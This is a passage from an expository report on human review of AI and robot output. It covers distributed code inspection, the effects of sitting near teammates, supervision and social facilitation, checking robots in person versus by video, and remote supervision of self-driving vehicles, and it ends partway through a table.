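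Giving reviewers more specific jobs did help. In another experiment, with 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers, some reviewers followed procedures for finding particular kinds of defect, while others used a general checklist or no set method. Those with specific procedures found more defects overall and were no worse at noticing defects outside their assigned kind. The checklist was no better than no method. This supports the earlier suggestion that two people reviewing an AI system's work should look at it in different ways. Reviewers in different cities could divide the work as easily as colleagues in one office.

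### Experiments on distributed inspection

As more companies spread their development across several sites, researchers began to ask how distant reviewers should discuss their findings. *A Controlled Experiment on the Effects of Synchronicity in Remote Inspection Meetings* (Calefato, Lanubile and Mallardo, 2007) compared synchronous with asynchronous communication. All the reviewers met remotely, so the experiment tested the effect of live communication, not physical distance.

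De Lucia, Fasano and colleagues, in *Evaluating distributed inspection through controlled experiments*, did include a face-to-face condition. In their web tool, WAIT, reviewers first search for defects alone. The tool treats a defect as real if at least two people report it, and highlights any that only one person reported. Reviewers can then re-examine the highlighted defects and resolve disagreements online, holding a live meeting only if disagreements remain. This procedure protects against the losses in Bianchi and colleagues' groups better than a majority vote, which would discard a correct finding made by only one person.

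In each of two experiments, 18 master's students formed six teams and inspected short Java programs. The researchers measured quality with the F-measure, which combines the share of true defects a team found with the share of its reported defects that were true. Times are in minutes, summed across each team's members.

| | Time | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: face-to-face inspection | 202 | 66 |
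| First experiment: WAIT | 171 | 67 |
| Second experiment: two people inspecting together | 86 | 69 |
| Second experiment: WAIT | 186 | 72 |

None of the differences in quality was statistically significant, but the researchers could have missed a moderate difference because each experiment had only six teams. The F-measure could also hide a difference of the kind found in the earlier experiments, because a team that finds more defects but reports more false positives can receive the same score as a more cautious team.

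The time saved with WAIT in the first experiment could also be due to chance. In the second experiment, the pairs were clearly faster, but the WAIT teams had three members. Every team also used WAIT in the first session and worked in pairs in the second, so practice may have helped the pairs.

The students worked in a university laboratory even when they used the distributed method. The experiments therefore tested a web-based procedure without the different time zones, unfamiliar colleagues and long waits for answers that reviewers at Lucent faced. They are some evidence that moving an inspection online does not greatly reduce its quality, but little evidence about the effects of working far apart for months.

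### What changes when teammates sit together

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied that longer-term question by following software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Colleagues had to review an engineer's changes and comment on them in GitHub before the changes could go into the live code. Usually one reviewer came from the engineer's own team and the other from elsewhere in the company.

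People did these reviews in writing wherever they sat, but the distance between teammates varied. Some teams were all in one building, while others were split between two buildings on the same campus, about ten minutes' walk apart. When the pandemic closed the offices in 2020, everyone worked remotely and this difference disappeared.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between two groups changes when an event affects one of them more. While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams received 23.9% more comments per program (a set of changes submitted for review) than engineers on two-building teams. After the closures, they received only 7.1% more, so the gap shrank by 16.8 percentage points. Accounting for lasting differences between individual engineers raised the estimate to 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per program.

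This comparison assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the closures, and the evidence for that is fairly good. Comments to the two groups had followed parallel trends before the closures. The closures did not change outside reviewers' distance from one group more than from the other, and those reviewers' comments showed no similar shift. If one-building teams had received more comments before the pandemic because their projects needed more review, outside reviewers should have commented more on those projects too.

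More comments do not necessarily mean that reviewers found more errors, but nitpicking is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers had outside engineers rate 5,377 comments and trained a program to predict the ratings of the rest. Comments that the program classed as helpful, well explained, actionable or likely to change the code fell by 21% to 23%, more than comments in general. However, the program's predictions were only 64% to 78% accurate, and a comment could fit any of these categories without catching an error.

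#### Short distances and single absences

Working a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as working several states apart. The company's teams held short daily meetings, and if one member could not attend in person, everyone usually joined by video. Engineers used these meetings to ask for reviews, and many preferred to ask in person. A team split between two buildings could therefore lose most of its face-to-face contact.

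Having one distant teammate also reduced feedback between colleagues who sat together. Two teammates in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback if another member of their team worked elsewhere. When a new colleague had to sit elsewhere because there was no free desk near the team, comments between the original members fell by about 1.7 per program compared with teams whose new colleague sat with them. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from 16 teams and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

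While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams asked 48% more follow-up questions about their reviews, and these exchanges accounted for about half of the extra feedback. These engineers also received comments from a wider range of people. After the offices closed, the losses were larger for young engineers, new hires and women, who began to receive feedback from fewer people.

#### Better code and less of it

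Emanuel and colleagues studied code quality during the company's return to the office. By then its headquarters had a single building, so they compared teams based entirely there with teams that had at least one member in another city or working permanently from home. When the company first asked engineers to come in two days a week, they averaged only 0.6 days, and code quality did not differ between the two groups of teams. When the company asked for three days, engineers averaged 1.9, and code quality differed between the groups.

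Engineers whose teammates were all at headquarters were then 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug, which the researchers defined as a change that the company had to reverse immediately and completely. This is a large reduction, since such bugs normally occurred in 3.5% of programs. They were also 2.2 points less likely to add files that someone later deleted, for which the usual rate was 15%. The improvement was mainly among young and recently hired engineers.

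This comparison is weaker than the one between neighbouring buildings, because engineers on scattered teams tended to be older and to do different work. The researchers adjusted for both, and nearly half of the engineers spent time on both kinds of team, which let them compare the same person in both settings. The difference appeared only when people actually came into the office, which also strengthens the comparison.

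But fewer bugs could mean that reviewers caught more of them or that engineers made fewer. The company's data don't show directly which happened, because the records of comments end in December 2020, when those of code quality begin. Learning was probably part of the reason. During the closures, engineers who had previously sat with their whole team were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs, even though everyone now worked remotely and received similar amounts of feedback.

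These benefits took time from experienced engineers, who wrote most of the feedback. While the offices were open, senior engineers on teams in one building wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the company's main code than those on teams split across two buildings. This difference disappeared after the offices closed. When engineers returned for three days a week, those on fully local teams wrote about 12% fewer programs than those on scattered teams, and the reduction was again among experienced engineers. One senior engineer called the findings "a punch in the gut", because she had felt more productive at home and had worried that she was mentoring less.

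### Why sitting together can help when meetings do not

These findings and those of the inspection experiments can both be true, because the two kinds of study measured different things. The experiments examined a single event, the meeting, whereas sitting together changes how often people ask for help and how much help they give during the rest of the week.

In the inspection experiments, the researchers chose the reviewers, gave them a document and told them how long to work. McCarthy and colleagues gave every method the same amount of time, so meetings left less time for searching alone. At the retailer, engineers decided whom to ask, and reviewers decided how carefully to read and how much to write. Sitting nearby seems to have led people to spend more time reviewing. Some of that time came from senior engineers' other work, as the fall in their output shows.

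Both sets of results therefore fit the idea that reviewers catch more when they spend more time reading. A two-hour meeting can reduce that time, while a colleague at the next desk asking for a review can increase it. This is only an inference, since no study described here measured reading time in both situations.

A company can also combine written review with working in the same place. The retailer's engineers wrote their comments online, much as Lucent's had done with HyperCode, and wrote more of them when they sat together. For remote teams, the hard part may be making it easy to ask questions. Regular video meetings do not seem to be enough, since the retailer's scattered teams already held them.

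### When an AI agent wrote the code

The reviewers in these studies checked code or documents that people had written. The evidence on how to search for errors should carry over fairly well to AI-written code, because reading a program line by line is a similar task whoever wrote it. A company could reasonably have two people review an agent's code separately and then discuss only the findings they disagree about.

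The benefits of proximity are harder to extend to AI-written code. At the retailer, the programmer could explain a strange line of code, learn from a comment and write better code the following month. An AI agent answers in writing whether the reviewer is in the office or at home. The person who gave the agent its instructions may sit nearby but, like the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, may not know why it wrote the code as it did.

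Comments on an agent's code may not improve the agent's later work unless someone uses them to change its instructions or training. If learning explains much of the reduction in bugs at the retailer, a company whose agents write most of its code could benefit less from seating its reviewers together. Junior employees might still learn from the comments how to recognize an agent's mistakes.

The burden on senior engineers could grow. An agent can produce code much faster than a colleague can, so the people best able to review it may get more requests than they can handle. Sitting near them would make it easier to ask for a review, but would not give them more time to do it.

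## A supervisor in the room or monitoring through the computer

The retailer's engineers got more feedback when they sat near their teammates, who could also see them working. People often work differently when someone is watching, even if the observer says nothing. A company worried about careless review might therefore seat a supervisor beside its reviewers, or use software to monitor those in other cities.

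Psychologists have studied the effects of an audience for more than a century under the name "social facilitation". They usually find that other people's presence improves performance on simple tasks and harms it on difficult ones. If the same is true of AI review, a supervisor would help someone looking for a mistyped digit and hinder someone judging whether a long argument makes sense.

### Simple and difficult tasks

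The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed the best-known explanation in 1965. He argued that other people's presence raises arousal, which makes people more likely to give their "dominant response", the one that comes most readily (Seitchik, Brown and Harkins, *Social Facilitation*, 2016). That response is usually right on a simple or well-practised task and usually wrong on a difficult or unfamiliar one.

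For example, an employee who has compared stock figures with delivery notes for years will readily object to a figure of 400 pallets when the note lists 40. The same employee might readily accept a ten-page argument for closing the warehouse because each step sounds reasonable. An observer should make both responses more likely, but only the first helps catch errors.

*Social facilitation* (Bond and Titus, 1983) combined the results of 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. The presence of others made people faster at simple tasks but slower and less accurate at complex ones. It improved accuracy on simple tasks only slightly, and that gain may be exaggerated if researchers left null results unpublished. The effects were small, explaining between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in a typical experiment.

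One reason may be that many participants who were supposedly alone had someone else in the room. In 96 of the 241 studies, the experimenter stayed with them.

Some of the earliest experiments used tasks similar to review. Simply Psychology's *Social Facilitation* describes studies by Floyd Allport, published in 1920, in which people worked alone or side by side without competing. When they worked beside others, they completed simple tasks faster, including crossing out items, but did worse on tasks that required careful reasoning.

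### Data entry with a supervisor or a computer

In these early studies the other people were physically present. *Computer Monitoring of Work Performance* (Aiello and Svec, 1993) extended the idea to "electronic presence", meaning monitoring through a computer.

Griffith (1993), in *Monitoring and Performance*, compared in-person supervision with computer monitoring. She hired 42 women for a simple data entry task. Some worked alone, some worked with a supervisor in the room, and the rest were monitored through the computer. The computer-monitored women seemed to do better than those working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about 14 women in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

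When a supervisor was in the room but not actively monitoring them, women performed somewhat worse than those working alone. Their performance rose significantly while the supervisor was monitoring them. A manager who sits near a reviewer while answering email might therefore be more of a distraction than a help.

Skill seems to matter too. In a later data entry experiment, highly skilled people keyed more entries when software monitored them, while less skilled people keyed fewer. This fits Zajonc's explanation, because a task that is simple for an expert can be difficult for a beginner. The same software could speed up experienced reviewers and slow down new ones.

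However, the number of entries keyed measures speed, and a reviewer can work faster by checking less. In a thesis on video monitoring, Munn measured speed and errors separately while participants crossed out vowels in a text for five minutes. Participants on camera completed significantly more of the task, but unobserved participants made significantly fewer errors. Some of the extra errors may simply reflect the extra work. Even so, a company that counted only the pages its reviewers finished would miss the extra errors and consider the camera a success.

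Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) combined data from a much larger number of workers (23,461 people across 94 samples) and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. They also found that monitoring was associated with more stress. Their analysis covers job performance in general, so it doesn't establish whether monitoring helps with error detection.

### Watching for rare signals

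Vigilance experiments are closer to error detection. A person watches a long series of ordinary events and must respond to an occasional signal. Performance usually declines as the session goes on, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. They have found it in air traffic control, security monitoring and airport baggage screening.

Someone who reviews the output of a good AI system has a similar job. If only one stock figure in a hundred is wrong, the reviewer keeps approving figures and may stop paying attention before the wrong one appears. But a written figure stays on the page, whereas the signals in many vigilance tasks vanish quickly. The decrement is also less consistent when people judge symbols such as numbers than when they tell apart simple sights or sounds.

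Victoria Claypoole and James Szalma, at the University of Central Florida (UCF), tested whether another person's presence improves performance. *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance* (2017) reports their first experiment, in which people raised fewer false alarms and responded faster when a supervisory figure was present.

In *Facilitating Sustained Attention* (2018), 132 people did a 24-minute vigilance task alone, with someone who was merely present, or with someone who was evaluating them. Those being evaluated raised significantly fewer false alarms than those who worked alone. Having someone merely present made no significant difference.

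A co-worker can also help, even without evaluating anyone. In *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload* (2018), 100 people did a 24-minute task either alone or beside someone who seemed to be working independently on the same thing. Those with a co-worker raised fewer false alarms and found the work no more stressful. They also found it less demanding, the opposite of what Claypoole and Szalma had expected. In the experiments on shared monitoring, by contrast, people checked less. One likely reason for the difference is that each person here had their own task, so nobody could leave it to the other.

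#### What fewer false alarms mean

The improvement that Claypoole and Szalma report in all three experiments is fewer false alarms, which could reflect better sensitivity or just a higher response criterion.

Reviewer A from the earlier example had a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose a supervisor sits down nearby and the false-alarm rate falls to 5%. If A still catches 70% of the faulty outputs, d′ rises from 1.81 to 2.17, and the supervisor has helped. But if A has only become more reluctant to flag anything, d′ stays at 1.81 and the hit rate falls to 56%.

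Zajonc's theory gives some reason to worry about the second case. When almost every output is correct, approval becomes the reviewer's dominant response, and an observer should strengthen it. This is an inference, but the observer's behaviour can affect the response criterion. In a later experiment at the same university, with 236 participants, people who heard unsupportive remarks during the task were more reluctant to respond than people who heard supportive ones. A supervisor who shows displeasure at every false alarm may well cause the reviewer to raise fewer false alarms but also to catch fewer real errors.

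These results also describe the session as a whole, so an observer could reduce false alarms from the first minute without slowing the decline in attention. A 24-minute task can't show whether the benefit would last through a working day. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Evaluative social presence can improve vigilance performance* that vigilance is still hard and stressful work, even with an evaluating observer.

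#### Electronic monitoring of the same kind of task

UCF's *Understanding Human Performance and Social Presence* describes Claypoole's doctoral research, which added electronic monitoring. In one experiment, monitoring by technology and an independent co-worker both improved performance. Another experiment had ten conditions, which combined different kinds of presence with an easier or harder version of the task. Several kinds of presence helped, and task difficulty did not change the effect.

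That last finding contradicts the usual prediction that an observer harms performance on difficult tasks. But Claypoole made the task harder by presenting events faster. Checking figures more quickly is different from following a complicated argument, so her result is little evidence of how an observer affects someone reviewing one.

Her results for electronic monitoring are also more favourable than those of Ravid and colleagues. The task may explain the difference, since watching for signals is dull and people may need a reason to keep trying. The duration may also explain it, if people get used to monitoring software after a few weeks. These studies don't directly support either explanation.

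### Cameras and shared screens on a video call

On a video call, a company can separately switch on or off the reviewer's camera, the sharing of the reviewer's screen, and the supervisor's camera. In *Deconstructing Mere Presence and Audience Effect During Videoconferencing*, Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2025) tested all three with 27 people who took part from home over Zoom.

Participants had 3.5 seconds to answer each of 320 visual puzzles. In the easy ones, they decided whether any of the images shared a particular shape or texture. In the difficult ones, they judged whether two pairs of images differed in the same way. A researcher stayed on the call throughout and, when visible, appeared as an animated character that copied the researcher's movements. Every participant worked with every combination of channels. The table shows the main differences.

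| | Channel off | Channel on |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's camera: accuracy on all puzzles | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| Participant's camera: accuracy on difficult puzzles | 74.8% | 78.0% |
| Screen sharing: time per correct answer on easy puzzles | 1.42 s | 1.37 s |

All three differences were statistically significant. Seeing the researcher's character had no significant effect on speed or accuracy. If the same is true of reviewers, a remote supervisor does not have to appear on screen to have an effect.

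The camera helped with difficult puzzles, although social facilitation theory predicts that it would hurt. However, neither its effect nor that of screen sharing differed significantly between easy and difficult puzzles, so the evidence is too weak to recommend cameras for hard tasks and shared screens for easy ones. Sutskova and colleagues made many comparisons with only 27 people, so some of the significant results could be due to chance.

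The camera's effect may not come from the researcher, because participants could also see themselves whenever their camera was on. Sutskova and colleagues cite earlier work in which people performed faster on video calls when they could see their own image. The researcher also stayed on the call when the camera was off, so that condition doesn't show how participants would perform alone.

In the same team's earlier study, *Impact of Video-Mediated Online Social Presence and Observance on Cognitive Performance*, people solved difficult puzzles more accurately when an animated character observed them, but a real person observing on video only made them faster at easy ones. Most supervisors appear on calls as themselves, so monitoring by video might speed up review without helping reviewers catch more errors.

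### A wrong digit and a long argument

Some review tasks closely resemble the simple tasks in these experiments. Comparing stock figures with delivery figures, for example, takes steady attention but little thought, much like data entry or crossing out vowels. An observer might help with such checks, particularly one who is actively evaluating the work. The most likely gains are faster work and fewer false alarms, but the company would still need to check that the hit rate had not fallen.

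The older evidence suggests that an observer is more likely to harm the review of a long argument or unfamiliar code. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* who missed silent defects often did the obvious thing and reran the example supplied with the task. If being watched strengthens people's first response, it might make them even less likely to think of testing another case, such as a refund.

Monitoring software could make this worse if it counts activity. Those programmers spent less of their time typing when they resolved a silent defect than when they missed one, so a supervisor watching a keystroke log would have thought the more successful reviewers were idle. People who know the software counts their keystrokes may avoid the long pauses in which they would have found the error.

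Nobody has tested this on AI outputs, and the video-call results suggest the opposite. A company could find out by planting errors of both kinds, watching reviewers on some days but not on others, and comparing how many they catch.

### Presence and accountability

An observer can affect people by being present or by evaluating them, and researchers have struggled to separate the two effects. Cottrell, Wack and colleagues (1968) had 45 students do a task in which learned verbal habits competed with each other. Students with two spectators gave more dominant responses than those who worked alone, but students with two people who were merely present did not. This agrees with Claypoole and Szalma's later finding that evaluation matters more than mere presence.

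Harkins got a different result in 1987, in experiments that Seitchik and colleagues describe. People did simple tasks, including a vigilance task, either alone or alongside someone else. Half believed that nobody could evaluate their results. Evaluation improved performance, but so did having another person there, even when people expected no evaluation. The other person was working on the same task, as in Claypoole and Szalma's experiment with a co-worker. Someone doing the same work may therefore help more than someone who just sits in the room.

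Even if evaluation is what matters, telling reviewers that they will be held accountable may not be enough. In a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, assigned accountability had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable checked more. An instruction or a supervisor's presence may not create that feeling. Individual feedback, which helped in the experiments on shared monitoring, is more promising. It also works at a distance, because a company can send a contractor a list of the planted errors they missed.

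Asking reviewers afterwards what they checked is less reliable. Pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues were prone to "remember" evidence they had expected to see but that was not there. A contractor who never opened the delivery note might likewise sincerely report that it confirmed the figure of 400 pallets. A log of the documents each reviewer opened would show that the note was never opened, without anyone having to watch them work, but it could not show whether a reviewer who did open the note had compared the two numbers.

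## Beside a robot or watching it on a screen

Some reviewers work in the same room as the machine whose output they check. Suppose the warehouse company buys a robot that drives along the aisles, counts pallets and announces its totals. One employee could walk beside it while another watches it on live video from an office across town.

The employee in the aisle beside the robot can look behind a stack that blocks its camera, so they may have better evidence that a total is wrong. But they may also find it harder to contradict a machine in front of them than one on a screen.

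No published experiment seems to have compared how many of a robot's errors people notice in person versus on video. The closest studies measure whether people do what a robot asks, whether they follow its wrong advice, or how well they correct an error they already know about.

### Doing what a robot asks

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, describe an earlier experiment in which a humanoid robot, either in the room or on live video, suggested throwing books into the trash. People in both settings readily greeted the robot and cooperated in moving books, but when it was physically present, they were more likely to follow its odd suggestion and also kept further away from it.

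One possible explanation is that people watching the video could not tell what the robot was pointing at. The researchers tested this by adding three-dimensional information that made its gestures clearer, but people still complied more with the robot in the room.

This does not show that people in the room were worse at noticing errors, because someone can think that throwing away a book is a mistake and do it anyway, perhaps assuming that the robot has a reason. In the museum study described earlier, some visitors told a robot that its account was correct but identified its errors on a questionnaire afterwards. In the warehouse, an unreported error stays in the stock figures whether or not an employee noticed it. The remedy depends on the cause, though, since an employee who misses errors needs better evidence and one who keeps quiet needs an easier way to object.

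The experiment also cannot show whether the robot's effect came from its physical body or from being in the same place as the participant. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) separates the two by surveying 33 experiments. People responded in much the same way to a robot on live video, which has a body but is somewhere else, and to an animated character on a screen, which has no body. They found the same robot more persuasive, viewed it more positively and performed better with it when it was in the room than when it was on video. Being in the same place therefore seems to matter more than having a body.

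Li's survey counted the direction of the effects but did not estimate their average size, so it does not show how much more persuasive a nearby robot is. Performing better with a robot is also different from checking its work better. For example, *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people made fewer mistakes in physical exercises when a robot was in the room than when it was on video. Following a robot closely helps when its instructions are right, but an employee who follows it more closely may be less likely to correct it when it has miscounted the paint.

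A robot in the room can also be distracting. In one experiment, people who talked with a real robot remembered less of the conversation than people who talked with a virtual one, and the researchers suggested that the physical robot's novelty had distracted them. Employees who remember less of what a robot said would find it harder to notice when it gives a total that contradicts an earlier one. The distraction may fade once they have worked beside the same robot for a month.

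A robot in the room is sometimes only slightly more persuasive than one on a screen. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) had 60 people search radar images for hostile vehicles. When participants asked to stop, a coach urged them to keep practising. The coach was a person, a small humanoid robot or a modified robot vacuum cleaner, and was either beside the participant or on live video. People complied with the robots for up to 11 minutes, though less than with the person. Physical presence had only weak effects in this study and in a second one with people used to a strict chain of command. With ten people for each combination of coach and setting, the first study could have missed a moderate effect.

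### Following a robot's wrong advice

Holbrook and colleagues' own experiment is closer to AI review because the robot gave advice that was often wrong. In each round of a simulated drone mission, 135 people saw eight images of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, which they could then change before deciding whether to fire a missile.

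Sixty-six participants saw a life-size robot in the room, and the other 69 saw an animated version of about the same height on a screen. In both settings, the robot warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. These figures imply they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. If keeping an answer counts as flagging the robot's advice, they flagged 47% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.5, a slight ability to recognize bad advice.

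The researchers found no difference between the robot in the room and the one on the screen. This is the best available evidence against the idea that physical presence makes a robot's errors harder to reject, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Participants rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent, and people who gave higher intelligence ratings followed the advice more often. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that both versions may have behaved so much like a person that physical presence made little further difference. The pallet-counting robot might behave less like a person, so their result may not apply to it.

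The people in the room also had no extra evidence. Nobody could inspect the place in the image, and standing next to the robot did not help them remember a symbol. The experiment is a useful test of persuasion, but it leaves out the main advantage of being in the aisle, which is that an employee who doubts the robot can count the pallets.

### Checking circuit boards after a robot

A robot can also affect review because it has already done part of the job. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) reports an experiment in Berlin in which 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. A blur covered each picture except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long.

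Twenty of the students believed that a robot arm called Panda had already checked the boards, and they saw its red marks on the pictures. The other 22 worked alone on the same pictures without marks. For the first three quarters of the experiment, the marks showed every defect. In the last quarter, five defects had no mark.

Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone. But by the available measures, they searched just as thoroughly. Both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each picture and, by the end, spent about 11 seconds on it, with no significant difference in either measure.

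This differs from experiments on social loafing in human groups, in which people who shared monitoring checked less. The Berlin researchers suggest that students moved the square across the boards as usual but paid less attention to what it uncovered. If so, timing reviewers on each file would not identify the careless ones, but planting errors in the files still could.

Practice is another possible explanation. Students who worked alone had to find 72 defects without help before the last quarter began, while the others had seen a red mark on every one. The students who had seen the marks may have been less skilled at finding unmarked defects, however hard they tried. The experiment cannot distinguish a lack of practice from reduced attention. In either case, a company could let reviewers search some items before they see the robot's marks.

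The statistical evidence is also modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, but the study needs to be repeated with more people. They did not report how often each group marked sound components as defective, so the students with the robot might have had a lower d′ or just a higher criterion.

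The experiment varied whether students shared responsibility with the robot and did not compare presence with distance. All the students walked past Panda on the way in, then worked behind a partition in the same room. Both groups could hear the robot, though for students who worked alone it was supposedly checking different boards. It actually inspected nothing, and the researchers had prepared the marks. The same drop in detection might therefore occur when software without a body marks the faults, as when an AI tool highlights suspicious lines of code.

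A robot in the room might still affect people the way an audience does. *Lean back or lean in?* cites an experiment in which people did simple and complex tasks alone, near another person or near a robot. The person and the robot both had the effect that social facilitation theory predicts, which is better performance on simple tasks and worse performance on complex ones. An employee beside the counting robot might therefore compare figures faster but be worse at working out why two counts disagree.

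### Correcting a robot's view of a table

Remote reviewers can use a virtual-reality (VR) headset instead of a flat screen. The headset places them inside a three-dimensional model of the robot's surroundings, which may provide some of the benefits of being there. Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Happily Error After* with 56 people and a robot arm.

A hammer, a screwdriver and a toy banana lay on a table in front of the robot, but its software always failed to register one of them. Participants saw a virtual table with the two objects the robot had registered, along with live camera images of the real table. They had to work out which object was missing and add it to the virtual table in the right place, so that the robot could pick it up. Everyone did four rounds with a headset and four on a flat screen with a mouse and keyboard. The results table shows the averages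 from the first round, which was for practice.

| Practice round | VR headset | Flat screen |
|---|---|---|
| Time to add the missing object | 81 s | 35 s |
| Time from adding it to asking the robot to pick it up | 135 s | 114 s |
| Times participants added the object | 1.15 | 3.07 |
| Distance from its true position | 5 cm | 4 cm |

Headset users took over twice as long as screen users to add the object, probably because the controllers were unfamiliar, but they rarely had to add it again. They got faster in the next three rounds, while screen users did not improve significantly. Headset users positioned the object more quickly overall and added it about a third fewer times, but their final placement was no more accurate.

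The time to add the object is the closest measure to error detection, since participants first had to work out what was missing. After the practice round, it did not differ significantly between the two interfaces overall. It is still weak evidence of how well people notice errors in ordinary work, because every round had exactly one missing object, whereas someone reviewing a robot's stock count does not know whether anything is missing.

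Many participants also moved objects that the robot had registered correctly. Wozniak and colleagues suggest that people could not easily tell what counted as an error because the virtual objects did not look exactly like the real ones. Employees checking a detailed virtual warehouse could similarly report a correctly placed pallet because the model showed it slightly out of place.

Most participants found VR easier and more useful and wanted to use it again, although some expected discomfort or headaches from longer sessions. Such preferences don't reliably predict performance. In *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026), pairs of people controlled a team of robots in either a shared or a private virtual workspace. They felt more aware of each other's actions in the shared workspace, and 21 of the 29 people who had a preference chose it,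 but pairs did not perform significantly better there.

### Real, filmed and simulated robots

Researchers often use films or simulations of robots because this is cheaper than bringing people into a laboratory. If people respond to filmed or simulated robots as they do to real ones, findings from remote studies could also apply to reviewers on site. The evidence is mixed, and it concerns impressions and helpfulness more than error detection.

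Tsoi and colleagues had 160 people either take part in an encounter with a mobile robot or watch a video of one. The encounters took place in a real laboratory or a simulation of it. People's impressions of the robot differed between real and simulated encounters, and between taking part and watching. The simulated encounters also felt like more work. But the people who met the real robot were recruited through flyers and word of mouth, while everyone else came from an online platform, so some of the differences may reflect who was recruited.

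In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) found better agreement between online and in-person results. They showed 385 people online videos, filmed from a pedestrian's point of view, of a four-legged robot that needed someone to open a door. Participants were more willing to help when the robot asked aloud than when it just waited. The researchers then repeated two of the conditions with 26 people who met the robot at a real door, and the results supported the online findings. Video may therefore be a reasonable substitute for testing whether people will respond to a clear request, but noticing an error is different because nobody points out what needs attention.

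The quality of the picture can also change how capable a robot seems. In *Investigating Human Perceptions of Robot Capabilities in Remote Human-Robot Team Tasks*, Canning, Donahue and Scheutz had 24 people supervise two robots through their cameras. One robot was real and the other was a simulated copy with the same abilities, but participants did not know this. They rated the real robot as more useful, at 4.5 out of 9 compared with 3.4, and as a better collaborator, although task performance was about the same with both. A sharper, more realistic picture could therefore give remote reviewers a better opinion of a robot than its work deserves. It is unknown whether they would then check it less.

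Distance also adds delay. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people controlled one robot nearby and another about 10,000 km away. They rated the distant robot as less responsive, probably in part because of the connection. Delay could hide a fault from a remote reviewer, who might blame the network when a robot hesitates because its motor is failing. An employee standing next to the robot would be less likely to make that mistake. This is an inference, since the study asked about people's experience and did not plant any faults.

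### Testing detection in the aisle

The strongest argument for reviewing a robot in person is that the reviewer can gather evidence the robot lacks. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* reports that the robot in the Vienna museum failed to detect 63 of the 726 objects that were not completely hidden, or about 9%. Visitors could compare its report with the shelves, while a remote reviewer might have had only its camera images.

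This advantage matters less when the robot reports its own failures. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a nursing robot with one operator on site and another working remotely. When the robot failed, it called one of them for help, so neither had to discover that something was wrong. Choosing the operator to suit the failure, instead of alternating between the two, shortened the task and helped the operators fix more failures in time. The warehouse's false total of 400 pallets would not trigger a call, because the robot has no record of having failed.

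An experiment on undetected errors could borrow its task from *My Caregiver the Cobot*. In that study, people watched a virtual robot arm move over a breakfast table while graphics showed which objects it had detected. After several seconds, the graphic for one object disappeared, and participants had to name that object as quickly as possible. Researchers could repeat the task with a real arm and table, and randomly assign people to sit beside it or watch by live video. They would also need some rounds in which nothing disappeared, to measure false alarms as well as hits.

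A third group should be free to walk around the table. If people seated beside the robot did no better than those on video, but people who could move caught more errors, the benefit would come from looking from other angles. The warehouse company could then try giving its remote reviewer a second camera to steer around the stacks.

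## Supervising a self-driving vehicle from the seat or from a control room

A person supervising a self-driving vehicle from the seat can feel it brake, hear a siren and look out of the side window. Someone in a control room has only what the vehicle's cameras and microphones send. Even the person in the seat can't walk around an object to check it while the vehicle is moving, as someone beside a warehouse robot can walk around a stack to check the robot's count.

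Suppose the warehouse company buys a self-driving truck to carry paint to a factory across town. A safety driver could sit in the cab and take the wheel when the truck makes a mistake. A remote driver could instead watch the trip on screens and, when necessary, drive the truck over a mobile network with a steering wheel and pedals. The company could also employ a remote assistant, who does not drive. When the truck's software cannot resolve a situation, it sends the assistant a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and acts on the answer.

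A safety driver, or a remote driver who watches the whole trip, can notice a mistake that the software has not detected. A remote assistant mostly sees cases that the software has flagged as uncertain. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, it does not request help, and the assistant has no chance to correct the mistake.

### What distance removes

Research on supervising vehicles relies heavily on situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley divided into three levels. People first perceive what is around them, then understand what it means, and then predict what will happen next. A driver near a stopped school bus has to see the flashing lights, understand that children are getting on, and expect that one may run across the road. A driver who hasn't seen the lights is unlikely to expect the child.

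*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) applies this model to remote operators. They see the road through cameras, a network and a screen, so some information is missing or late at the first level, which weakens the other two. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that the difference is large enough to require changes to the standard classifications of automated driving, which assume the driver is in the vehicle.

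The table gives examples of faults in the paint truck that each kind of loss could hide.

| What is missing or late | A fault it could hide |
|---|---|
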